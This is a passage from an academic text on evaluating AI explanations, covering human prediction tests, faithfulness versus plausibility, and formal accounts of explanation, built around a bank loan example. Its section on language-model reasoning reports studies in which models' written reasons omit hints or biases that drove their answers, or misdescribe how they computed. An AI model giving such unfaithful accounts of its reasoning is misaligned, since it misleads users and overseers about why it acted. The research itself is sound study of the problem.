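Instead of relying on people's ratings, researchers can give people a task. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tasks that test this. In forward simulation, a participant receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant receives an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and works out how the output would change if the input were different.

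The forward task can be trivial, because the explanation may give the answer away. LIME, for instance, displays the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, closed this loophole by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. Their forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 cases, each with the correct answer and the model's output, but without explanations.
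2. She puts these cases away and predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new ones.
3. She returns to the original 16 cases, which now come with explanations.
4. She puts them away again and makes a second prediction for each of the new cases.

The estimated effect of the explanations is

change = accuracy in step 4 − accuracy in step 2.

If a participant gets 20 of 32 cases right before the explanations and 24 afterwards, her accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points, from 62.5% to 75%. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. That is slightly too strong, because participants also study the same examples a second time, which could help on its own. Comparing them with a group that restudied the examples without explanations would measure this effect.

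In the counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, its correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input. She predicts the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. She can consult the explanation while she answers, so this test relies less on memory than the forward test, in which some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

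Test scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. If a test of the loan model included only refused applicants, someone who believed that the bank refuses everybody would get full marks. A subtler problem arises when a model is usually right, because participants can score well by ignoring it and giving what they think is the correct answer. Language models used much the same shortcut in the tests by Poché and colleagues. To prevent this shortcut, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the output.

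Another shortcut is to compare each new case with the most similar familiar one. A loan officer can do this without knowing the rule if new applicants resemble old ones. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, is designed to prevent this by drawing the test questions from a different distribution than the examples, so that a good score requires extrapolation.

### Predicting every refusal from a wrong picture

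Suppose that every low-income applicant to the bank so far also had high debt. A customer adviser who has looked through the files believes that the bank refuses people with high debt and ignores income. He will correctly predict every decision in those files. But he will also tell the applicant to pay off her debts and apply again, and the bank will refuse her because her income is low.

A test that included someone with low debt and low income would expose his mistake. No applicant would expose the mistake of an auditor who believes that the program adds up points, as in the earlier example, when it actually applies the OR rule directly. The table shows what each would predict for every possible applicant.

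| Debt | Income | Model's decision | Adviser: "refuse if debt is high" | Auditor: "refuse at one point or more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (2 points) |
| High | Not low | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (1 point) |
| Not high | Low | Refuse | Approve | Refuse (1 point) |
| Not high | Not low | Approve | Approve | Approve (0 points) |

The auditor gets all four right, so testing only decisions cannot distinguish his understanding from the correct one. Inference equivariance, a formal condition on explanations, also concerns agreement between a person's conclusions and a model's output.

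His mistake would matter mainly to someone who wanted to modify the program. The adviser's mistake is serious for his customers, even though he may score 100% on a test of past cases.

A high score is good evidence that a person can predict the model on cases like those in the test, but weaker evidence that she knows how it works. A low score could mean that the explanation is wrong or that it is correct but unusable, and only a separate check against the model can show which. As *ALMANACS* notes, a complete and faithful description of a model contains everything needed to predict its outputs. But a person given a printout of a million weights would still fail the test.

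### Whether explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks for two tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and predicting from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

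Before seeing explanations, the students predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the income data. LIME, which gives each input a weight, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). On the reviews it raised accuracy by only 1 point, well within the margin of error. A method that compares each input with a typical case, or prototype, raised accuracy by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests (interval roughly 1 to 18) but showed no benefit in the forward tests. A combination of four kinds of explanation had no clear effect on either task.

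Hase and Bansal's results are weak evidence that explanations help. They compared five methods, separately by type of data and by type of test, for a total of twenty estimates. Two were significant at the usual 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance if none of the methods worked. The intervals are also wide enough that the methods could have real benefits the study was too small to detect.

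An explanation can be correct and still be useless for prediction. In one example, the network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor, a method that produces a rule for each output, gave that one word as the condition. The students then had to predict the output for an altered sentence in which the film was "teary". Anchor's rule did not help them because it applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet". The rule "If debt is high, refuse" has the same limitation, since an applicant who has paid off her debts cannot infer from it whether she will be approved.

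The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the result for the income data was similar. Hase and Bansal rightly say that this does not rule out a relationship. But it gives developers little reason to expect that the method users prefer will be the more useful one.

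### Whether they helped people catch errors and decide better

A person may predict a model's output well and still use the model badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that multiplies a flat's features, such as floor area, by fixed numbers and adds the results.

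The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online. Some saw a model that used two features and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, and the other half saw only its output. Another group had no model. Everyone saw the same flats, and both models gave the same rounded price for each flat, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the researchers had presented the model. After ten practice flats, participants went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

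People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, because they had only a short sum to work out. But seeing the formula didn't help them use the model. On ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two flats in the test were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got similar results in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to nationwide US levels.

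Their other two experiments suggest that the formula took up attention that people needed for the flat itself. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who were shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants were told in a note that a flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A loan officer who works through the bank's rule line by line might similarly overlook that somebody has entered a monthly income as a yearly one.

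These results show that being able to simulate a model well does not guarantee detecting its errors, and they suggest that when and how a person sees an explanation can matter as much as its content. They do not show that transparency is generally harmful, because the participants were lay people estimating prices of flats they had no intention of buying, and the mistakes were all of one kind. An engineer looking for a fault in the formula would need transparency.

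Other studies have had similarly mixed results. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) reviews experiments in which explanations helped less than expected, had no effect or made people's performance worse. Both experts and lay people misread the explanations. For example, people shown diagrams of decision trees assumed that the first question in the tree was the most important. A tree for the loan model might check debt first, and income only if debt is not high, but it would make exactly the same decisions if the order were reversed.

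### An experiment on being able to act

If comprehension and enabledness are different, an explanation might improve one without improving the other. *Bridging the Dual Nature* tested this in 2026 with explanations of the board game *Quarto!*. Players place pieces with four properties on a grid and try to complete a row of pieces that share a property. Each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place next.

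The 104 participants were students who did not know the game. Trained assistants, posing as fellow participants, explained it to them in conversation and without the board. Some students heard an explanation focused on the pieces and rules, some heard one about goals and tactics, and some heard one that connected the two by saying how the rules make certain tactics possible. Every assistant gave all three kinds, so that differences between assistants would not distort the comparison. Afterwards the students answered 25 true-or-false questions about the game, as a test of comprehension, and chose what to do in six illustrated positions, as a test of enabledness.

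Students given rules and students given tactics did equally well on both tests, although the researchers had expected rules to favour comprehension and tactics to favour enabledness. Students who heard the connected explanations did no better on comprehension, but they did better on enabledness than the other two groups taken together. The difference accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in scores (p = .030).

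That result is fragile. It is no longer statistically significant (p = .111) if the two participants the researchers excluded for inattention are included. A direct comparison of all three groups was not significant either, and answers to the six questions on enabledness were not very consistent with one another. Explanations that concentrated on the rules were also much shorter, averaging under four and a half minutes, compared with more than seven and a half for the connected ones.

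The study also involved people explaining a game, so its findings may not apply to AI explanations. It does suggest that a letter connecting the rule with its consequences ("either problem is enough, so you would need to deal with both") might help customers to act even if it did not improve their answers to questions about the rule. A bank could test this. The students could also ask questions, which most XAI evaluations do not allow. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, object that such evaluations typically show people an explanation once and measure their response.

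### Three levels of evaluation

How far a study's result applies to real decisions depends partly on who took part and what they had to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim used these factors to sort evaluations into three levels, which Sokol and Vogt summarise.

An *application-grounded* evaluation uses real people doing the real task. For the loan model, researchers might give loan officers explanations with real applications and measure how many mistakes they catch. A *human-grounded* evaluation also uses real people but gives them a simpler task, such as predicting the decisions for invented applicants. A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers might count the conditions in a rule, assuming shorter rules are easier to follow, or run a faithfulness test, which compares an explanation with the model.

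"Human-grounded" here means that the evidence comes from tests on people. Researchers also use "grounding" in two other senses: connecting an explanation's words to things in the world, and reaching a shared understanding between two speakers.

The experiments with film reviews and flats were human-grounded. Their simplified tasks let the researchers balance the cases and give everyone the same predictions, which would be difficult in a working bank. But the results may not carry over to real settings. Sokol and Vogt report that tests with domain experts, real data and real tasks can yield very different results from simplified ones, and that people's own reports can contradict their performance on objective tasks.

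They propose to test the parts of an explanation system separately. Algorithmic checks would establish whether the method's output is right, and user studies would establish whether people can use it as presented. Separate tests would show whether a low simulatability score is due to the content or the presentation. They also suggest that new methods for generating counterfactuals need only technical checks, because researchers have already tested that type of explanation thoroughly on people. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that otherwise identical studies can give different results in different contexts. For example, the applicant might learn from a correct counterfactual that the bank would have approved her with less debt and a higher income. The bank would have to test the explanation on applicants to find out whether they think they must change both or that either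 would be enough.

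## Why an explanation can convince without being true of the model

A bank can test its refusal letters on applicants to see whether they understand the reasons given and what they conclude from them. These tests can't establish whether the reasons are true of the model, because the applicants don't know how it works. If the bank keeps rewriting its letters until customers are satisfied, it may end up giving reasons that everyone accepts but that had nothing to do with the refusals.

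### Four reasons for one refusal

Faithfulness (how accurately an explanation describes what the model does) and plausibility (how convincing it seems) can come apart in either direction. The bank's model refuses anyone whose debt is high or whose income is low, and takes nothing else into account. The applicant has both problems, and the bank might give her any of these reasons:

| Reason given | Faithful? | Plausible to her? |
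|---|---|---|
| "Your debt is high and your income is low. Either is enough for a refusal." | Yes | Yes |
| "We would have refused you even if you had a million euros in savings." | Yes | No |
| "You have an unstable job history." | No | Yes |
| "You applied on a Tuesday." | No | No |

The statement about savings is accurate, because the rule ignores savings, but she would probably think somebody had made a mistake. The statement about her job history is the most dangerous. If she really has changed jobs twice in the past year, her own memory seems to confirm the letter, even though it is wrong about the model. She may stay for two years in a job she dislikes, apply again with the same debt and income, and be refused again. The remark about Tuesday does less harm, because she would not believe it.

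How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader, but whether it is true of the model does not. A loan officer who knows the rule, for example, would accept the statement about savings at once and reject the one about jobs.

The third letter could go out without anyone at the bank lying. The bank might train a program to write letters using thousands that loan officers wrote in the past, many of which mention job changes. The program would learn what explanations usually look like. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg describe this kind of generator in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and point out that nothing in its training ties its output to the model's reasoning.

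Jacovi and Goldberg add that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring how well people work with a system doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what influenced the output.

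The adviser who wrongly thought that the bank ignored income still predicted every past decision correctly. This counts against the more hopeful view of prediction tests in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024). Pinto and Paquette argue that asking people to predict a model's outputs measures faithfulness as well as intelligibility, since people need an accurate explanation to predict correctly.

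### The intentions people read into an explanation

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an accurate record of what a system did can give people a false idea of why it did it. They draw on social attribution, the psychological term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions. In a study published in 1944 by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who notices that a translation program always makes "doctor" masculine may similarly conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

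Their main example is a two-stage text classifier. A selector highlights a few words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had called the highlighted words a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. Suppose such a system wrongly classifies this film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It highlights "disappointed". A reader would understandably, but mistakenly, assume that the system had given that word too much weight.

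In Jacovi and Goldberg's scenario, the selector had associated "Iran" with negative reviews, and this association had in effect already determined the negative output. The selector sent the word "disappointed" to the predictor because its training rewarded highlights like those people choose, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the output. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, but the reader takes it to show what determined the output.

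The selector could also encode its decision in which part of the text it highlights, for instance the beginning for one category and the end for another. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to predict a system's output from the positions of the highlights, without seeing the words. For one system that classified film reviews, the program was correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pattern therefore carried information about the output, and nothing in the design prevented the predictor from using it, though this doesn't prove that the predictor did.

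Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for *aligned faithfulness*, which has two conditions. The explanation must accurately describe causes of the decision, and the system must behave as people will assume when they see the explanation. Readers might take a highlight as a summary on which the system based its decision, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. The two-stage design can't guarantee that either reading is correct. They propose reversing the order. The model first decides from the whole text, then the selector chooses some words, and a final check confirms that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. People can then safely read the highlight as evidence for the decision.

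The sentence "Your debt is high" would pass a similar check on the refused application, because high debt is enough for a refusal whatever the income. But the applicant may read it as the whole reason and conclude that she only has to pay off her debts. So the bank would also have to tell her what kind of reason it is giving, for example by writing "one sufficient reason is".

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against making explanations more plausible as a remedy for people misreading them, and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem. Their reason is clearest when the model is wrong. An explanation that shows the steps that led to the mistake lets the user see that they don't make sense, but a system that has learned to give convincing reasons will give them for the mistake too. They would let the user understand the steps first and then judge whether those steps are reasonable.

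Pinto and Paquette, who partly disagree with Jacovi and Goldberg, treat plausibility, meaning agreement with human intuition, as a prerequisite for intelligibility, because people struggle to make sense of an explanation that conflicts with what they expect. Yet they also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is a sign of a fault in the model, and a person has to understand the explanation to notice the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg's position is stronger, because an explanation can be intelligible without being plausible. For example, LIME's finding that a classifier recognised atheists by the word "Posting" was intelligible, and it was useful because it was implausible.

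### Separating the evidence from what people make of it

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, offer a way to locate this kind of error. They split an explanation into *evidence*, which is objective information taken from the model, and an *interpretation*, which gives the evidence a meaning. For a model *M* with input *x* and output *ŷ*, an extraction method ξ produces the evidence

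*e* = ξ(*x*, *ŷ*, *M*)

and an interpretation *g* turns it into the explanation

*E* = *g*(*e*, *x*, *ŷ*, *M*).

In this framework, the scores of ½ for debt and ½ for income are evidence, and only an interpretation of them can be faithful or unfaithful, because the numbers alone are neither true nor false. An accurate interpretation is that debt and income had the same effect on average, over both orders of adding them. It would be false to interpret the scores as meaning that each factor contributed half of the decision, so that paying off your debts gets you halfway to a loan.

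Rizzo and colleagues treat a model as a chain of steps. For each step *i*, the explanatory potential εᵢ is the extent to which the evidence bears on that step, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes what the step does. As an example of how to combine them, they suggest

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ,

where Φ is the faithfulness of the whole explanation and the sum covers all the steps that involve the evidence.

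Rizzo and colleagues apply this to *attention*, a mechanism in neural networks that gives different weights to different parts of the input. In a simple case, the network turns each word *j* into a list of numbers *x̄*ⱼ, forms the weighted sum Σ αⱼ*x̄*ⱼ, and computes its output from this sum. The weights αⱼ are the evidence, and the usual interpretation is that a word with a large weight was important for the output. They measure the explanatory potential ε by the attention layer's share of the network's parameters, the numbers fitted in training. If the layer has 2,000 of 10,000 parameters, ε = 0.2. An interpretation with φ = 0.5 would contribute 0.1 to the total, and one with φ = 0 would contribute nothing, even if the weights looked striking on a chart.

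Rizzo and colleagues say research has disproved the usual interpretation, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* reports only that some studies have cast doubt on it. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, for example, trained models that imitated another model's decisions but gave different explanations for them. They also found that some explanations did carry useful information about the model.

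The formula gives no method for finding φ, which is the hardest part. Counting parameters is also a crude measure of explanatory potential. In the loan model, the single number that separates high debt from lower debt may determine most refusals. And since φ can't fall below zero, a false claim doesn't lower the total. If two steps with ε = 0.3 each are described perfectly, the total is 0.6. Adding an invented account of a third step leaves it at 0.6, although the explanation is now more misleading.

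For a social account of explanation, the formula's most important omission is the reader. It scores the interpretation the explainer had in mind, but the applicant forms her own. If she reads the two halves as "halfway to a loan", the explanation may have a high Φ while her belief is false. Rizzo and colleagues know that people often interpret evidence by attributing intentions to a system, and they leave plausibility to user studies. But a plausibility study would measure whether she found the explanation convincing, and she might well find it convincing despite misreading it.

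### Whether a language model's written reasons match what drove its answer

Written reasons invite social attribution more than scores do, because they look like a person's account of her own thinking. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that involve step-by-step reasoning, and estimated that about 22% relied on the reasoning as an account of how the model worked. One of their counterexamples comes from other researchers, who traced the internal computations by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, using an entry for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

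Researchers can rarely trace a model's computations in this way, so most experiments change the input and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "the answer is C" and once without. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

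Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than the number of parameters did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but final answers are also shorter and may leave out more for that reason alone. A bank customer who received only the final answer usually would not learn about the hint.

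These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, the rates differed by more than 30 percentage points. Rates of 39% in one study and 80% in another therefore don't establish that models have become more likely to acknowledge their reasons.

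Hints are also artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned influences in more realistic tasks, including loan approval. They asked seven language models to act as loan officers and assess 2,500 invented applications. For each characteristic they tested, they wrote two versions of an application that differed only in that characteristic. They reported a characteristic as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

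Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants who belonged to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. Either explanation would convince a customer who saw only that one. Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, mostly without mentioning gender.

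These effects are small, and most of the stated reasons may have been accurate for most applicants. Some individual decisions may have changed because of the new wording rather than religion, in which case there was no religious influence to acknowledge. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that a rewritten application can differ in unintended ways. But the overall shift in one direction shows an influence that a person could not have discovered by reading the reasons.

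Another approach is to remove steps from a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this one step at a time for 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason at length, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. The general-purpose models usually gave the same answer without the removed step, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative.

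A sentence can state a sufficient reason for an answer even if removing it wouldn't change the answer. Suppose a model reasons, "Her debt is high. Her income is low. So I refuse." If we remove either of the first two sentences, the other still justifies a refusal, so both are decorative by the removal test. Barez and colleagues' test has the same problem, because it treats a statement as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite wouldn't change the model's answer. Tests of this kind are better at detecting a single chain of reasoning than several independent reasons.

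Even where the text does influence the outcome, people may not see how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from two models' solutions to simple maths problems and had the models regenerate a later sentence. They asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In one case, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would skip as filler. The models got all of these problems right, so the test was about how the text developed rather than what determined the answer, and a reader could fail it and still understand why the answer was correct.

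The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests will tell researchers less as models improve and stop falling for hints, and they measure whether explanations help to predict behaviour instead. A model under test answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted what it would answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

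gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, which suggests that the models' own explanations contained some information about the model and not just common sense about patients.

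However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, saying that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The stated principle was clear, respectable and easy to apply, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would let the car continue again.

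Together these experiments suggest that written reasons contain real information about what models will do, but also omit influences, sometimes in a large share of the cases designed to reveal them. A reader can't tell whether an explanation omits an influence from its text, or from whether the answer is correct, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. A better check is to change a suspected influence and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* with an ordinary mistake by Google's Gemma model, which had misstated the range of a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the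 names had misled it. Even so, they don't treat the explanations their method produces as established, because many probably miss something.

### Whether understanding can still be the goal

The applicant who believes the story about her job history may feel that she understands why the bank refused her a loan, but she understands only the letter. Because the story isn't true of the model, she can't use it to predict what the bank will do if she applies again, or to get a loan.

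The danger is compatible with the claim that explanations should aim at human understanding, but it means that studying humans is not enough to find out whether an explanation has achieved this. The person has to understand the real model, and checking that requires comparing what they now believe with what the model does.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every useful explanation simplifies and is therefore never wholly accurate. Because an explanation loses information, it will differ from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or ranges of inputs. Barez and colleagues, who are severe critics of written reasoning, also do not require it to mention every computation. They cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that an idealised account of a model's causes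 may be enough for meaningful understanding.

A simplified explanation is different from an invented one. "Either high debt or low income leads to a refusal" may leave out how the program adds up points, but everything the applicant is likely to infer from it about her own prospects is true. "You have an unstable job history" is invented, because her job history played no part in the refusal. The difficult cases are in between, where what the explanation says is true but it leaves out something that matters to its reader.

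An average faithfulness score can hide such a case. The adviser's rule, "refuse if debt is high", is wrong for only one of the four possible kinds of applicant, but the refused applicant will become that kind if she pays off her debts.

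## Formal definitions that include the person who asks

Whether an omission matters depends on who receives the explanation. "Refuse if debt is high" might be enough for someone who wants a rough idea of how the bank lends, but not for an applicant who is about to pay off her debts. A definition based only on the model and the text of the explanation would treat both cases the same, so several formal frameworks add a variable for the person receiving the explanation. The variable represents different things in different frameworks, such as the person's question, existing knowledge or goals. Each framework is limited by the quality of its information about the person, and it is often unclear where that information would come from.

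### The question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described why-questions in terms of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact the person asks about. The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, the topic is the refusal, and the contrast class probably contains refusal and approval. She may want to know what in her application led to the refusal. Under another relevance relation, she would be using the same words to ask why the bank has the rule it applied to her, and a good answer might mention the bank's losses on earlier loans.

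Changing the contrast class also changes the question. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, recounts how the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used this story. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

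In his earlier survey of more than 250 papers, Miller found that people's why-questions generally have a contrast of this kind, though they often leave it unspoken. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is usually what they expected. The foil therefore reveals something about their mental model. It also shortens the answer. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture as a crow and not a magpie, the answer can give just the difference in colour and leave out the beak and feathers, which magpies also have.

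People also mention only a few of the causes they know about. If a barn burns down after somebody drops a cigarette in the hay, people blame the cigarette and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Germund Hesslow explained this with two conditions that compare the barn with others that did not burn. A cause is an adequate explanation if it would have started a fire in the other barns, and if this barn would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails the first condition because the other barns had oxygen and did not burn.

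When the refused applicant is compared with applicants whom the bank approved, high debt meets Hesslow's first condition, since the bank would have refused any of them if their debt had been high. But it fails the second, because without high debt she would still have had a low income and been refused. Low income fails for the same reason. Only the two together are adequate, provided that "without them" means with neither high debt nor low income.

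Miller reaches the same answer with a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that an explanation of "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a difference between what led to P and what would have been needed for Q. Miller represents each difference as a pair. For the applicant, the pairs are

⟨debt high, debt not high⟩ and ⟨income low, income not low⟩.

The first half of each pair describes her application, and the second half describes an application that the bank would approve. Miller proves that changing all the differences at once would bring about the foil. Changing only one would not get her approved, so a full answer to "Why refused rather than approved?" must include both debt and income.

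The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", so the contrast adds nothing. He is right about the loan model, because it has only two outputs and refusing someone is the same as not approving her. Miller shows that when the fact (P) and the foil (Q) are the only possible outcomes, the contrast picks out the same variables as an ordinary causal explanation.

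The contrast in a question affects the answer once there is a third outcome. Suppose the bank starts offering a smaller loan to people with high debt and an adequate income, while still refusing anyone whose income is low. If the applicant asks why she did not get the full loan, the answer includes debt and income, but if she asks why she did not get even the smaller one, the answer is income alone. Under the original rule, the answer to the second question is that the model cannot offer smaller loans. Miller likewise thinks that someone who asks about an impossible foil should hear that it is impossible, rather than get a list of differences.

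He treats comparisons between two real events separately. Suppose an applicant has high debt and a good income. She got a loan last year, when the bank refused only people with both high debt and low income, but was refused this year under the present rule. She asks, "Why did you refuse me now but not then?" Her debt and income are the same, so the answer has to cite the change in the rule.

The explainer gets all this information from the person, which is an advantage over frameworks in which it has to guess what she believes. MYCIN already let its users ask why it had *not* done something. But an applicant who writes only "Why did you refuse me?" hasn't stated the foil, so the bank has to infer it or ask. Her question also doesn't show how much of the answer she already knows, since she could ask it in the same words whether or not she had read her credit report.

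### What the person already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make the knowledge of the person who asks part of their definition of explanation, which dates from 2005. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the person is unsure about and that, if true, would be a cause of what she wants explained. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Hearing that he worked with asbestos for years can explain his illness to someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but someone who knows about his job and not about this link needs to hear about the link instead.

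The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that determine their values. For the loan, let *D* = 1 mean high debt, *L* = 1 low income and *R* = 1 refusal. The equation is

*R* = max(*D*, *L*),

so that *R* is 1 if either *D* or *L* is 1. A *context* settles everything that the equations leave open, which here means the values of *D* and *L*. Write (1, 0) for an applicant with high debt and an income that is not low. The person's knowledge is a set *K* of contexts that she considers possible, and she knows whatever is true in all of them.

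Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the applicant's high debt counts as a cause of her refusal even though her low income alone would have led the bank to refuse her. The definition lets us suppose that her income was not low. The bank would then refuse her if her debt was high and approve her if it was not, so the decision would depend on her debt.

A fact or combination of facts *X* explains an event relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

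- EX1: The event happens in every context in *K*, so the person accepts that it happened.
- EX2: In every context in *K* where *X* is true, *X* is a sufficient cause of the event. A sufficient cause may contain superfluous facts.
- EX3: No part of *X* would meet EX2 on its own.
- EX4: *X* is true in some contexts in *K* and false in others, so the person does not already know whether it is true.

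Suppose the applicant knows the bank's rule and the decision but neither of her scores. She can rule out (0, 0), because the bank would then have approved her, so *K* contains (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Your debt is high" is an explanation for her because it meets all four conditions. The bank refuses her in all three contexts, so EX1 holds. Her debt is high in (1, 1) and (1, 0) and is a cause of the refusal in both, so EX2 holds. EX3 holds because a single fact cannot be made shorter. EX4 holds because her debt is not high in (0, 1), so she does not know whether it is high. By the same reasoning, "your income is low" is also an explanation for her.

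The loan officer knows the rule and has seen that her debt is high. His *K* contains only (1, 1) and (1, 0). "Her debt is high" fails EX4 because it is true in both contexts. "Her income is low" meets all four conditions: the bank refuses her in both contexts, low income is a cause where it is present, and he does not know whether her income is low. So it is the only explanation for him.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the same refusal has different explanations for two people who know different things, which a list of causes does not capture. The definition also implies, strangely, that the officer lacked an explanation and that her income supplies it, even though he could already deduce the refusal from the rule and the debt. He learns a further ground for refusal, which is useful if he wants to advise her, but the definition does not refer to his plans.

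The result is worse for the applicant. EX3 rules out "Your debt is high and your income is low" as an explanation because either half would be enough on its own. But she needs both halves to answer "Why refused rather than approved?" If she were told only "your debt is high", she could see that debt might not be the only problem, since she knows the rule, but she could not tell whether her income was a problem too.

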